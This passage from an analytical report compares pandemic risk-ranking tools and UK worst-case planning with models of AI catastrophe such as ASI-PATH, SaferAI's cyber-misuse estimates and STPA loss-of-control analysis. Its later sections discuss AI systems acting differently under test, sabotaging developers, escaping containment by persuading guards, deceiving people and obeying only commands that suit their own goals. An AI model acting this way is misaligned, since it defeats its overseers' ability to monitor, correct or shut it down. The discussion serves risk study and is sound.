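A virus's score can fall even as human cases rise. An H3N2 virus from pigs scored 6.5 for emergence in 2011, after 12 human cases. There were 309 more cases the next year, but specialists lowered the score to 6.1, mainly because blood tests had shown that many adults already had some immunity.

H5N1 is a less reassuring case. In June 2021 specialists used TIPRA to assess clade 2.3.4.4b, the group of H5 viruses that includes the cattle virus. They gave it 4.53 for likelihood and 4.18 for impact, the lowest of the eleven assessments on both measures. None of the seven known human cases had shown symptoms, and the virus was poorly adapted to mammals. By late 2022 it had reached North and South America, and by December 2024 it had infected 720 dairy herds in 15 US states, according to WHO's *Risk Assessment Report using TIPRA* (2025).

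CDC's emergence score for this group rose from 5.13 in 2023 to 5.79 in 2024, though five other viruses in its 2024 comparison scored higher for emergence than the Texas strain. In its newest assessments, CDC (2025) also rated two more strains, from California and Washington, as moderate. The virus has continued to infect farm workers, and *Bird Flu Pandemic Risk Dumpster Fire* (Rasmussen, 2026) describes an outbreak in Yakima County, Washington, in which one person has died. The virus still does not spread efficiently between people, so the low score of 2021 may prove accurate about the likelihood of a pandemic, but it was a poor guide to how many opportunities the virus would get to adapt to people.

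### Before 2009 and 2019

The 2009 pandemic virus came from pigs, while much of the attention was on H5N1 in birds (Harrington, Kackos and Webby, 2021, *The evolution and future of influenza pandemic preparedness*). CDC and WHO built their tools afterwards. In 2017, WHO's specialists tried its tool, TIPRA, on an earlier pig virus that had supplied six of the pandemic virus's eight gene segments, using only information from before the pandemic. The virus scored between 5.46 and 6.03 for likelihood, which puts it sixth or seventh among the eleven assessments, and 4.36 for impact.

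Yamaji and colleagues regard this as a proof of principle. The result is mildly encouraging, since the pig virus scored higher for likelihood than at least three of the four H5 assessments. With the tool in early 2009, officials might have shifted some of their attention from birds to pigs. But the specialists knew which virus had caused a pandemic, and they did not score other candidate viruses of the time in the same way. They also scored a relative of the pandemic virus, because surveillance had not found the virus itself before it spread.

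The surveillance project behind SpillOver also missed SARS-CoV-2, although it tested 74,635 wild animals in 28 countries between 2009 and 2019 and discovered 721 viruses. Grange and colleagues could score SARS-CoV-2 only after the pandemic had begun, using infections in zoo tigers, lions and mink. They expected its rank to rise as scientists studied it more.

The ranking's developers described it as validated because its top 12 viruses were all known to infect people. Budeski and Lipsitch tested this claim and found that eight of the 31 factors give a virus a higher score if it has already infected people or spread widely among them. They removed those eight factors, kept the weights of the other 23 and recalculated every score.

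To compare the two versions, they measured how often a randomly chosen virus known to infect people outscored a randomly chosen virus not known to. Guessing would give 50%. The original scores gave 94%, and the scores without the eight factors gave 73%. Removing the factors also replaced nine of the top ten viruses, and eight of the nine new ones are not known to have infected anyone.

So SpillOver does better than chance without the hindsight, but much less well than it first appeared. Even 73% may be too high. Two of the remaining factors that best separate the groups are the number of host species and the geographical range, and scientists find more hosts in more places for viruses they have studied intensively. The figure could also be too low, because some of the viruses counted as errors may infect people in future or may already have done so unnoticed. As a better test, Budeski and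 Lipsitch suggest scoring viruses on the data available at past dates and checking whether those that later infected people ranked high at the time. Reconstructing what scientists knew at each date would be difficult.

### Prediction or surveillance

Some virologists think efforts to predict which virus will cause a pandemic are misdirected. In *Pandemics: spend on surveillance, not prediction*, Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen (2018) argued that outbreaks are too rare, and animal viruses too numerous, for anyone to predict which virus will emerge. They wanted the money spent on watching for new infections in people, especially where people and animals mix. Wille, Geoghegan and Holmes (2021) added in *How accurately can we assess zoonotic risk?* that scientists have sampled only a tiny and unrepresentative part of the world's viruses.

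Grange and colleagues' own figures support this. They cite an estimate that mammals and birds carry 1.67 million undescribed viruses, about 1,900 for every virus on their list of 887. Even a perfect ranking of that list would probably not include the next pandemic virus. The virologist Colin Parrish told Scientific American that the factors in SpillOver had mattered in past cases, but that unforeseeable factors could raise the risk from other viruses.

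Burke and Trock reply that people often mistakenly think IRAT is meant to predict pandemics. It gives officials a consistent way to compare known viruses and shows where data are missing. For example, in 2014 specialists scored ten groups of H5N1 virus by the risk they posed given the vaccines already in the US stockpile. The health department chose the third-ranked group, which scored 5.61 against the top group's 5.99, because it also considered production deadlines and contracts.

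The reply is sound for the stockpile, since laboratories can measure how well a vaccine matches a virus. It does not fully answer the critics, because a tool for setting priorities must still rank viruses in roughly the right order, even if its probabilities are wrong. Otherwise officials will spend money on the wrong viruses.

Ranking and surveillance also depend on each other. Surveillance finds more viruses than laboratories can study in detail, so someone has to choose among them. *Improving pandemic influenza risk assessment* says that better assessment is valuable only if viruses are found before they spread widely. CEPI's *From SpillOver to Disease X* proposes ranking whole families, which is one way to handle unlisted viruses. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, could then prepare for a family even if the member that causes the next pandemic is still unknown.

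### Rating AI models by what they can do

AI developers face a similar problem when they rate new models by dangerous capability, such as how much a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The catastrophe these ratings are meant to warn of has not happened, so nobody can check them against past cases. If a developer restricts a highly rated model and no harm follows, we can't tell whether the restriction worked or the rating was wrong, just as with H7N9. An untested capability is like H7N9's missing laboratory result, and treating it as absent makes the model look safer than the evidence supports.

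The parallel with AI fails because the ratings serve different purposes. For officials with a limited vaccine budget, a ranking of viruses can be enough. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether its risk is acceptable, and a model can be less dangerous than its rivals but still too dangerous to release. The developer can also withhold the model, whereas nobody decides whether a bird flu virus emerges.

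In some ways AI models are easier to assess than viruses. A developer knows which models it has built, while the next pandemic virus is probably not on any list. Developers can also run trials in which volunteers attempt a harmless substitute for a dangerous task, some with the model's help and some without. Virologists can't ethically test whether H5N1 spreads between people, so they test whether it spreads between ferrets.

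But an AI model, unlike a virus, might behave differently because it is in a test. A developer that rates its own models has a commercial reason to prefer low ratings, an incentive that does not exist for viruses. Ratings may also go out of date faster than virus scores, because users can connect a released model to new tools that give it abilities it lacked when the developer tested it.

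## What went wrong with the UK's single worst-case pandemic scenario?

Risk-ranking tools compare known viruses, but a government also has to prepare hospitals, schools and the economy for a pandemic whose cause nobody knows yet. Before 2020, UK officials did this by writing one severe scenario for each kind of hazard. Their only pandemic-scale scenario was for influenza, but a coronavirus caused the 2020 pandemic.

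### One scenario for each hazard

The UK government keeps a classified assessment of the worst emergencies the country could face, now called the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. Officials represent each hazard by a reasonable worst-case scenario. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes.

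Officials score each scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, which covers deaths, economic cost and several other kinds of harm. For accidents and natural hazards, likelihood now means the chance of the scenario occurring in the next five years, and a score of 4 covers anything from 5% to 25%. The two scores place each hazard on a grid, where ministers can compare a flood with a power cut. In event-tree terms, officials describe one route through the tree and leave out the other branches.

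The two scores may not describe the same event. Heather Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first from the Covid-19 public inquiry she chairs, describes what officials told Matt Hancock when he became Health Secretary in 2018. They put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, based on three in the twentieth century, and said the worst case would kill 750,000 people. The 3% a year, or about 14% over five years, covers influenza pandemics of any severity, but only a very bad one would kill that many people. Two of the three, in 1957 and 1968, were far milder. Multiplying 3% by 750,000 gives an average of 22,500 deaths a year, which is right only if every pandemic is a worst case.

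### Influenza and SARS

The assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 had two scenarios for infectious disease in people.

| Year | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: people who fall ill | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: people who fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
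| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The health department based the second scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which Hallett calls a significant error. An expert committee had advised in 2013 that a new infectious disease was likely, but said it could not estimate the disease's impact. Officials nevertheless planned for about 200 deaths. COVID-19 killed about 250 times as many people in the UK in its first six months, or about 51,000 according to the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) from UKHSA, the UK's public health agency.

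Officials also left all countermeasures out of the influenza scenario, because they thought the effects too hard to predict, but in the 2019 scenario for the other disease they assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. The only scenario that relied on tracing had 2,000 cases, so neither scenario gave officials a reason to build a tracing service that could handle millions.

Planning for influenza focused much more on coping with illness and death than on stopping the spread. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had raised this problem with the Prime Minister in October 2013, writing that officials used the assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but unevenly for preventing them. He made the same point twice more in 2014.

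From 2008 to 2019, the assessments also repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for this plan, the government could not produce it. The Inquiry received only an interim SARS plan from 2003 and an internal plan for MERS, a related disease. Health agencies had written both for their own use or as part of a wider response. Hallett was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed.

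### Two diseases with the same death toll

Suppose that two invented diseases would each kill 800,000 people in the UK if nobody took any countermeasures. At the start of either outbreak, each infected person infects two others on average, a number that epidemiologists call R. In the simplest epidemic model, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, satisfies

z = 1 − exp(−R × z).

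For R = 2, this gives about 80% for both diseases. On the risk grid they would have the same impact score.

The diseases differ in when people pass them on. With the fast disease, most people infect others before anyone can test them and trace their contacts, so only 20% of transmission happens late enough for tracers to prevent, compared with 70% for the slow disease. If tracers prevent four-fifths of this late transmission, R falls by 16% to 1.68 for the fast disease and by 56% to 0.88 for the slow one, whose outbreak then dies out because R is below 1.

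Now suppose the government can afford either a tracing service or extra hospital care that prevents 30% of deaths from either disease.

| Preparation | Deaths from the fast disease | Deaths from the slow disease |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Hospital care | 560,000 | 560,000 |
| Tracing | About 685,000 | Few, if tracing starts early |

Officials who plan only for the fast disease will choose hospital care. If the slow disease arrives instead, more than half a million more people will die than if they had chosen the tracing service. Hospital care can be the wrong choice even if the fast disease is more likely. If we assume that nobody dies from the slow disease when there is tracing, the tracing service gives fewer expected deaths as long as the slow disease has more than about an 18% chance of being the next one. So even if officials were right that influenza was the most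 likely pandemic, that was not enough reason to prepare only for influenza.

COVID-19 was somewhere between the two. People often infected others before they had symptoms, so contact tracing alone would probably not have contained it, though a large tracing service could have slowed it.

### Harm from the response

A scenario with no countermeasures also gives officials no reason to study what countermeasures would cost. In July 2019 Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, wrote to Katharine Hammond, head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which produced the assessments. He warned that the method did not sufficiently capture how one risk can cause or worsen another. Hammond agreed to explore the problem, but the pandemic began a few months later.

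In April 2022, a government board noted that lockdown had partly caused a 25% fall in economic output between February and April 2020. It also noted that the assessments still did not fully cover the risks of such measures. Hallett found that officials had also paid too little attention to people whose poverty or poor health made them vulnerable to the disease or the response. The Scottish assessment, for example, mostly just replaced the UK's population figures with Scotland's.

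### Was a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable?

Several departments told the Inquiry that COVID-19 was a "black swan", a catastrophe so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. Hallett rejected this because SARS and MERS were recent coronavirus outbreaks. Her argument is easier to make after 2020, since health workers had contained SARS, MERS had not become a pandemic, and a planner in 2019 would have had other virus families to consider.

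But Hallett's conclusion does not depend on anyone having guessed the right virus. Officials could have written a scenario for an unnamed new disease that spread as widely as influenza. The expert advice of 2013 had left open how large such an outbreak could be. Analysts had already imagined this kind of cause, so officials did not face the harder problem of planning for one that nobody had thought of.

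Hammond gave the best defence of the old approach. She told the Inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything, so officials used scenarios to identify the resources the country would need and planned to adapt those resources in an emergency. She also said her office did not realistically have the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios. Experts throughout the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest danger, and Hallett accepts that it was and still is. Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, only partly agreed that planners had neglected prevention, since a government also needs a practical plan for when prevention fails.

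The staff shortage was probably real, but one extra scenario would have been enough to show the gap. Adapting existing preparations also works only if they are useful against the new disease. Extra hospital beds and plans for managing deaths would help in most pandemics, but influenza drugs do little against a coronavirus, and there was no large tracing service to adapt.

The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method for the government in 2021, recommended assessing a range of scenarios for each risk. It also advised officials to set priorities mainly by impact and preparedness, because likelihood is often hard to estimate. Hallett agreed that likelihood should carry less weight. But likelihood still has to carry some weight, because otherwise every imaginable catastrophe would have an equal claim on a limited budget.

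### The worst case in early 2020

Hallett's second report, published in November 2025, covers ministers' decisions during the pandemic. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, Hallett called February 2020 a "lost month". She found that all four UK governments knew that up to 80% of the population would be infected in the reasonable worst case, but still failed to appreciate the danger, partly because of misleading assurances that the country was well prepared.

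Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* describes the evidence that Mark Sedwill, the country's most senior civil servant when the pandemic began, gave the Inquiry in 2023. He thought the government was slow because it concentrated too much on whether the worst case would occur and too little on what was likely to happen.

The chance of the worst case depends on what the government does. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance is 80% if ministers wait a month and 5% if they act at once. An adviser who is 90% sure that they will act at once puts the overall chance at

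0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%.

A minister who is told the risk is 12.5% may see no reason to act quickly, but the figure is low only because the adviser expects ministers to act quickly. To decide, ministers need the two conditional probabilities, which are 80% if they don't act quickly and 5% if they do.

A review of the 2009 influenza pandemic had already reported concern that people might mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. If Sedwill is right, ministers in 2020 made nearly the opposite mistake by treating the worst case as a remote possibility, when it was roughly what would happen if they did nothing.

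### Recommendation 3 and the reply

In Recommendation 3 of the first report, Hallett asked the four governments to stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios. She said they should assess a wider range of scenarios, consider prevention as well as consequences, and analyse how risks combine. Their assessments should also cover long-term risks, the effects on vulnerable people, and what the country is able to do.

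The UK government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on one scenario alone, and said its guidance already required departments to write several. But it kept the reasonable worst case as "the appropriate benchmark for developing generic response capabilities", meaning capabilities useful in many kinds of emergency.

There is a good case for a common benchmark. Hospitals, councils and power companies have to work together in an emergency, which is difficult if each has planned for a different one, and buyers of protective equipment need to know how much to order. Such a benchmark is adequate when the preparations depend only on the size of the emergency, but not when they also depend on how the disease spreads, as the choice between hospital care and contact tracing does.

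In its *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), the Cabinet Office promised to begin reviewing the method in late 2025 and to consider giving alternative scenarios more prominence. It had also started work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot that assesses how well the country could respond to a broader range of scenarios.

### What had changed by late 2026

Officials first changed the scenario before the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) reported. In the 2022 assessment, an extract of which the Inquiry published, they replaced influenza with a pandemic that had an "unassumed transmission route". They assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die, about 840,000 in all. The 2019 influenza scenario had the same percentages, with 820,000 deaths among 32.8 million people who fell ill, so the assumed severity had not changed.

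A later entry in the public register, the Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, still bases the main scenario on an influenza-like illness and leaves out successful countermeasures. But it lists variations, including a new coronavirus and a sexually transmitted infection, and calls for contact tracing that can expand quickly. The pandemic scenario in the 2026 register, published in July, still has up to half the population falling ill. Its likelihood is 5–25% over five years.

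UKHSA went further in June 2026 by publishing separate scenarios for influenza and a coronavirus. In the influenza scenario, 33.5 million people fall ill, while the coronavirus scenario has 10 million confirmed infections and 100,000 deaths in the first year. This is much closer to what Hallett asked for, but readers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the virus and how much from the response. UKHSA adapted the influenza scenario from the register's pandemic, in which the disease spreads before anyone can stop it, but the coronavirus scenario includes testing, restrictions and a vaccine that takes about three months to develop.

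The new coronavirus is also about as severe and transmissible as the last one, much as officials had based their earlier scenario on SARS. UKHSA thought its method was unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical disease and expected such a disease to resemble one of its existing scenarios. It assessed nearly all of its 22 risks in isolation.

Planning has changed more than the register has. In March 2026 the government replaced its 2011 influenza strategy with the *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which covers five routes of transmission: through the air, through food and water, through blood or sex, by touch, and by carriers such as mosquitoes. The government aims to have a tested response plan for each route. According to the *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026), it has backed the strategy with about £1 billion.

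Planning by route of transmission prepares the country for a much wider range of diseases than influenza, but it would not distinguish between the two invented diseases above if both spread through the air. For those, planners also need to consider how soon people become infectious. Exercise Pegasus rehearsed the national response to a pandemic with thousands of participants. The government plans to publish the full findings in winter 2026.

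### Named threats in AI safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and some other AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and describe how they will respond if a model has them. The lists are short and mainly cover help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A developer could repeat the UK's mistake by assuming that safeguards against a listed threat will also work against other threats of similar severity.

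For example, a customer might use an AI model to attack a power grid, or an AI system might sabotage its own developer's computers, and the two could do equal damage. Filtering customers' requests and closing their accounts would help only against the customer's attack. To guard against sabotage by the system, the developer needs to monitor its own use of it and be able to shut it down quickly.

A short list of threats is therefore more dangerous when each safeguard works against only a few of them. Protecting a model from theft helps whatever the thief wants it for, but a filter that blocks questions about biology does nothing to prevent a cyberattack. Adding a category for "unknown threats" would not help much by itself, because testers would have nothing definite to measure, a difficulty UKHSA also had with a hypothetical disease. A developer could instead write several contrasting versions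 of each named threat and check which safeguards work against all of them.

Developers can revise the list before each release, but they also need to state whether each risk estimate assumes that the safeguards work. An estimate that includes safeguards is not comparable with one that leaves them out, just as the influenza and SARS scenarios were not comparable. If a risk is low only because of a safeguard, the low estimate is not a reason to remove that safeguard.

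## Which models of AI catastrophe have borrowed these methods?

Most safety frameworks do not require AI developers to estimate how likely harm is, or how much their safeguards reduce it. Researchers who want such estimates have borrowed from the older models of accidents and war. Two of them, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, published a fault tree for AI catastrophe three years after the 2013 fault tree for inadvertent nuclear war, which they built with a co-author.

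### A fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a tree called ASI-PATH. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The tree covers one kind of scenario, in which people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, and it produces a series of increasingly intelligent AIs, a process known as takeoff. The resulting superintelligence gains enough power to dominate the world, called a decisive strategic advantage, and uses it to cause a global catastrophe such as human extinction.

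That catastrophe is the top event. It occurs only if all six of these conditions hold:

1. Takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
2. Somebody builds a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the superintelligence gains a decisive advantage.
4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum treat each condition as either true or false. To calculate the probability of the top event, an analyst would need the probability of each condition given the ones before it, and moderate disagreements about these would compound. Six conditions at 90% each give the top event a probability of 53%, while six at 50% give 1.6%.

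Some of the conditions are also easy to get wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that nobody could deter a superintelligence that already had a decisive advantage. If so, the sixth condition is almost certain once the third holds, and an analyst who considered deterrence separately and put it at 50% would wrongly halve the total. The first condition, that takeoff is possible, is either true or false, so a probability for it measures only our ignorance, whereas NORAD's false alarms were events that analysts could count to get a rate.

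### Down the branches

The second condition has an OR gate below it, because there are several ways to build a seed AI. One is to copy a whole human brain in software, which takes three steps joined by an AND gate: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model. The others are new designs, including a general AI about as capable as a person and a specialised AI that is good at AI research but worse than people at most other things.

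Containment has two parts, limits on takeoff and restraints on the finished superintelligence. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either part fails, and then that the AI gains its advantage only if both fail. The second version fits their definition of containment, since a superintelligence that stays confined has no decisive advantage. If each part independently fails half the time, containment fails 75% of the time under the first version (an OR gate) and 25% under the second (an AND gate).

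Limits on takeoff can fail during a hard takeoff, which is too fast for people to intervene, or during a soft one, which is slow enough for them to try. Restraints on a superintelligence fail if developers never use any or if the AI escapes, for example by persuading its guards to release it.

A hard takeoff has much the same effect as a crisis in the nuclear tree. It makes containment harder and leaves no time to correct the AI's goals, so the third and fourth conditions tend to hold together. In an invented example, hard and soft takeoffs are equally likely, and containment and attempts at safe goals each fail 90% of the time in a hard takeoff and 30% in a soft one. Each fails 60% of the time overall, so treating them as independent would put the chance that both fail at 36%, when the correct figure is 45%.

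Timing also affects both branches, in opposite directions. Barrett and Baum cite arguments that a seed AI built early would take off more slowly because its hardware would be slower. But building it early leaves less time to work out how to make its goals safe.

They had the most trouble with the fourth condition and drew it in two ways. One version lists three approaches to making the AI's goals safe: proving mathematically before launch that the goals will stay safe, training the AI towards safe goals during takeoff, or something else. Each approach can fail because nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the programmers make a mistake, an adversary interferes, or for some other reason. Each failure can happen before or during takeoff, so this condition alone has 30 endpoints.

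The other version lists safety measures that developers could build into the seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction, and any others. Barrett and Baum did not know whether one of these would be enough or an AI would need all of them, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose each of the four measures independently fails 30% of the time.

- If any one measure is enough, all four must fail: 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%
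- If all four are necessary, one failure is enough: 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

More precise failure rates for the individual measures would barely narrow that gap. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each gate its own probability. Even odds would give 38%, which is far from the answer under either gate.

### What the nuclear tree had, and what has changed since

The nuclear tree used alarm counts from 1977 to 1983 for its first steps, but relied on guesses for the later ones. ASI-PATH has no such data for any of its branches. Barrett and Baum left quantifying the model to future research, arguing that the task required care but was not hopeless.

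The model also includes five decisions, which make it partly an influence diagram. The decisions are whether to set up review boards for risky research, encourage safety research, enhance human abilities, confine the AI, and use some AIs to restrain others. The diagram shows which branches each decision would affect. It has no numbers, so it cannot show which decision would help most, whereas analysts could use the nuclear tree to compare moving submarines with lowering alert levels.

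Several of the tree's details are now out of date. Copying a human brain was one of its two main routes to a seed AI, but today's leading systems are language models, which don't fit neatly into any of the other listed routes. Developers release one general-purpose model after another and use each to help build the next, so it is hard to say when somebody creates a seed AI. Barrett and Baum's examples of confinement are an AI that can only answer questions and one with no connection to the outside world, but companies now sell AI agents that browse the web and run code.

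Developers have mostly tried to make AI safe by training it, which is closer to the tree's second approach than to mathematical proof, though some researchers still argue for proof. Developers also monitor their systems in use, a safeguard that is not among the five decisions. The six main conditions are general enough to still apply, but an analyst would have to redraw most of the tree below them to reflect these changes.

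### Bands of risk

Most models that have appeared since 2025 start from present-day AI systems. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) into a general procedure for assessing these systems. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the actions it can take and the parts of society it could affect. They look for dangers that could arise whether the system does something well or badly. They then trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from the harms to the system.

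Murray and colleagues quote the formula that Wisakanto's team suggests for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse).

Assessors place the result in a broad band instead of giving a precise figure. This is sensible when data are poor, but a safeguard that halved the risk might leave it in the same band and so appear to have no effect.

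### From a scenario to a number

The research organisation SaferAI gives its estimates in dollars. Its method starts with combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. For cybercrime there were 560 of these, too many to model, so the researchers chose nine that were realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate each scenario with the same formula:

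annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success.

Their worked example is ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. The first estimate assumes the criminals get no useful help from AI.

- Attackers: 10 groups of about ten people
- Attempts: 200 a year per group
- Chance of success: 6.4%
- Damage: about $0.8 million, made up of $650,000 to recover and an average ransom of $165,000

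The product is about $102 million a year, from 128 successful attacks. The chance of success is only 6.4% because an attack has many steps and all of them must work. Ten steps that each succeeded 76% of the time would give the same figure.

Murray and colleagues then checked whether their result was plausible. It implies that each group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which they found plausible. If all of the roughly 3,000 people they thought were doing this kind of work brought in as much, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. Nobody could check the nuclear tree or ASI-PATH this way. The check is rough, though, because it covers ransoms but not recovery costs, which make up most of the damage. The number of groups is also very uncertain. Their range of 1 to 40 would by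 itself move the estimated total damage from $10 million to $410 million.

To account for AI, they use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A language model playing five kinds of security specialist estimates what each input would be if the criminals had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Monte Carlo sampling then gives a distribution for the annual damage.

| AI available to the criminals | Most likely annual damage | Middle 90% of results |
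|---|---|---|
| The best of October 2025 | $103 million | $9 million to $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve every benchmark task | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The two rows of the table are comparable with each other, and the most likely damage roughly doubles between them. The $103 million is not comparable with the earlier $102 million, so their closeness does not show that AI adds almost nothing. The earlier figure multiplies best guesses, while the new one is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. The second row assumes that companies do not improve their defences, even though they could use the same AI.

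In seven of the nine scenarios, average harm was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without it. Average harm was lower for ransomware against large companies and for espionage by a leading state. Murray and colleagues attribute these decreases partly to the shape of the language model's ranges. The ranges without AI had long tails of very high values, which raise the average. The language model's ranges were often narrower and more even, so the average could fall although the model predicted little change. The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

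Their models are formally Bayesian networks. The benchmark score is a variable with arrows to the attack steps and to the other inputs, so better AI raises many of them at once, as a crisis does in the nuclear models. The networks can give the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but not the chance that one step succeeds given that another has failed. For most purposes they work as a chain of AND gates with a shared cause at the top.

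Murray and colleagues' methodology paper also mentions Luca Righetti and John Halstead (2025), who estimated how much the chance of a deliberate epidemic would rise if a trial showed that AI made novices more capable by a given amount. Because these estimates are conditional on its result, developers can prepare them before anyone runs the trial.

### A network for setting thresholds

A team led by Krystal Jackson has proposed a Bayesian network for a different purpose, to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a risk threshold. At that point a government or developer would have to act, perhaps by pausing a release or ordering an audit. The network includes defences as variables, so an analyst can change a defence and see how the probability changes. It leaves out the detail about individual attacks that SaferAI's scenarios contain.

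In their 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues compare this proposal with SaferAI's method and conclude that different questions may need different models. In the ransomware example, suppose a regulator set the threshold at $1 billion a year. With the AI of October 2025, the top 5% of results are above $1.7 billion, so the chance of exceeding the threshold is more than 5%. The exact chance depends on the extreme results, which come from the least certain inputs. By contrast, a company choosing between two defences mostly needs to know which prevents more damage, and errors that affect both equally will not change the answer.

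The 22 experts at the workshop broadly agreed that the field would need several models. Jackson and colleagues consider it useful if two models rank the same safeguard above another, even if their estimates of annual damage differ greatly. A shared ranking helps in choosing between safeguards but, like the bioterrorism ranking, does not show whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The two methods share some weaknesses. Arrows in a Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so an ordinary network cannot represent attackers adapting to defences that respond to attacks. Modellers can get round this by repeating the variables for each month or year, but then they have to estimate many more probabilities. Dependence between inputs is also hard to model, because the number of pairs that might be related rises from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues report that most current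 models assume independence, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others too. That assumption makes the chance that every step succeeds look too low, as in the earlier example of two safeguards in a crisis.

### Modelling control instead of failures

SaferAI's method starts with the harm criminals do without AI. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no such baseline, and there are no known groups of attackers to count. Most researchers who model loss of control therefore describe how it could happen without estimating how likely it is.

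Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use a method from safety engineering called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The lead author is Steve Barrett, who also worked on SaferAI's models, not the Anthony Barrett of the nuclear tree. STPA is meant to catch accidents in which every component works as designed. The analyst draws a loop in which a controller sends commands to a process and receives reports back. Here the controllers are people and the process contains an AI. The analyst then takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

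- The controllers do not give it when it is needed.
- They give it when it is not needed.
- They give it at the wrong time.
- They keep it up for too long or not long enough.

The last step is to look for causes. For example, staff may give the command to shut an AI down too late because the AI works much faster than they do. Or the AI may have goals of its own and obey only commands that do not conflict with them.

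A fault tree could include all of these as events, so STPA's main advantage is that it helps analysts find them. Fault trees can also handle timing. The nuclear tree used a formula for the chance that staff would not explain an alarm before leaders had to decide. Suppose an AI needs 10 minutes to do something irreversible, and its supervisors take an average of 30 minutes to notice and stop it. The same formula gives a 72% chance, exp(−10/30), that they are too late.

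Barrett and colleagues cover only one simple loop, in which people supervise a system already in use. They leave out groups of interacting AIs, as well as AI self-improvement, the central step in ASI-PATH. They don't settle whether the method could work for a superintelligence. In its favour, they note that analysts have used STPA on organisations, where a chief executive controls thousands of people who are collectively far more capable than the executive, but they concede that an AI could act faster than an organisation and deceive people on a larger scale. If designers cannot find a control structure that would work for a planned system, they would see that as a reason not to build it.

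### Routes to an existential catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, follow the consequences further than the other models do. They distinguish three endpoints: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation that nobody can reverse, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. On one route, an initial harm spreads, people fail to stop it, and the survivors of the resulting catastrophe fail to recover. On the other there may be no disaster at all, because people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. The total is

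P(endpoint) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(endpoint without a catastrophe),

where Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints after a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki call their work a failure-mode analysis but do not follow the standard engineering procedure of that name, and they do not estimate the probability of extinction.

If, to use invented figures, the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the chance of avoiding the endpoints afterwards is 95%, the chance of reaching an endpoint through catastrophe is 0.5%. If there is also a 1% chance of reaching one gradually, the total triples to 1.5%. A model that includes only the first route gives the second a probability of zero.

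The models also differ in how they define the top event. Barrett and Baum assumed, for their model, that losing control of the future to a superintelligence was not in itself a catastrophe, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki count a permanent loss of influence as one. If AI systems took charge permanently but treated people well, that would be a catastrophe in the second model but not in the first, so probabilities from the two would not be comparable.

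| Model | Main concern | Type of model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Loss of control | Fault tree with decisions | Pathways |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | AI systems in general | PRA procedure | Bands of likelihood and severity |
| Murray and colleagues | Misuse | Simple Bayesian networks | Distribution of annual damage |
| Jackson's proposal | Misuse | Bayesian network | Probability of crossing a threshold |
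| Barrett and colleagues | Loss of control | Control loop | Table of causes |
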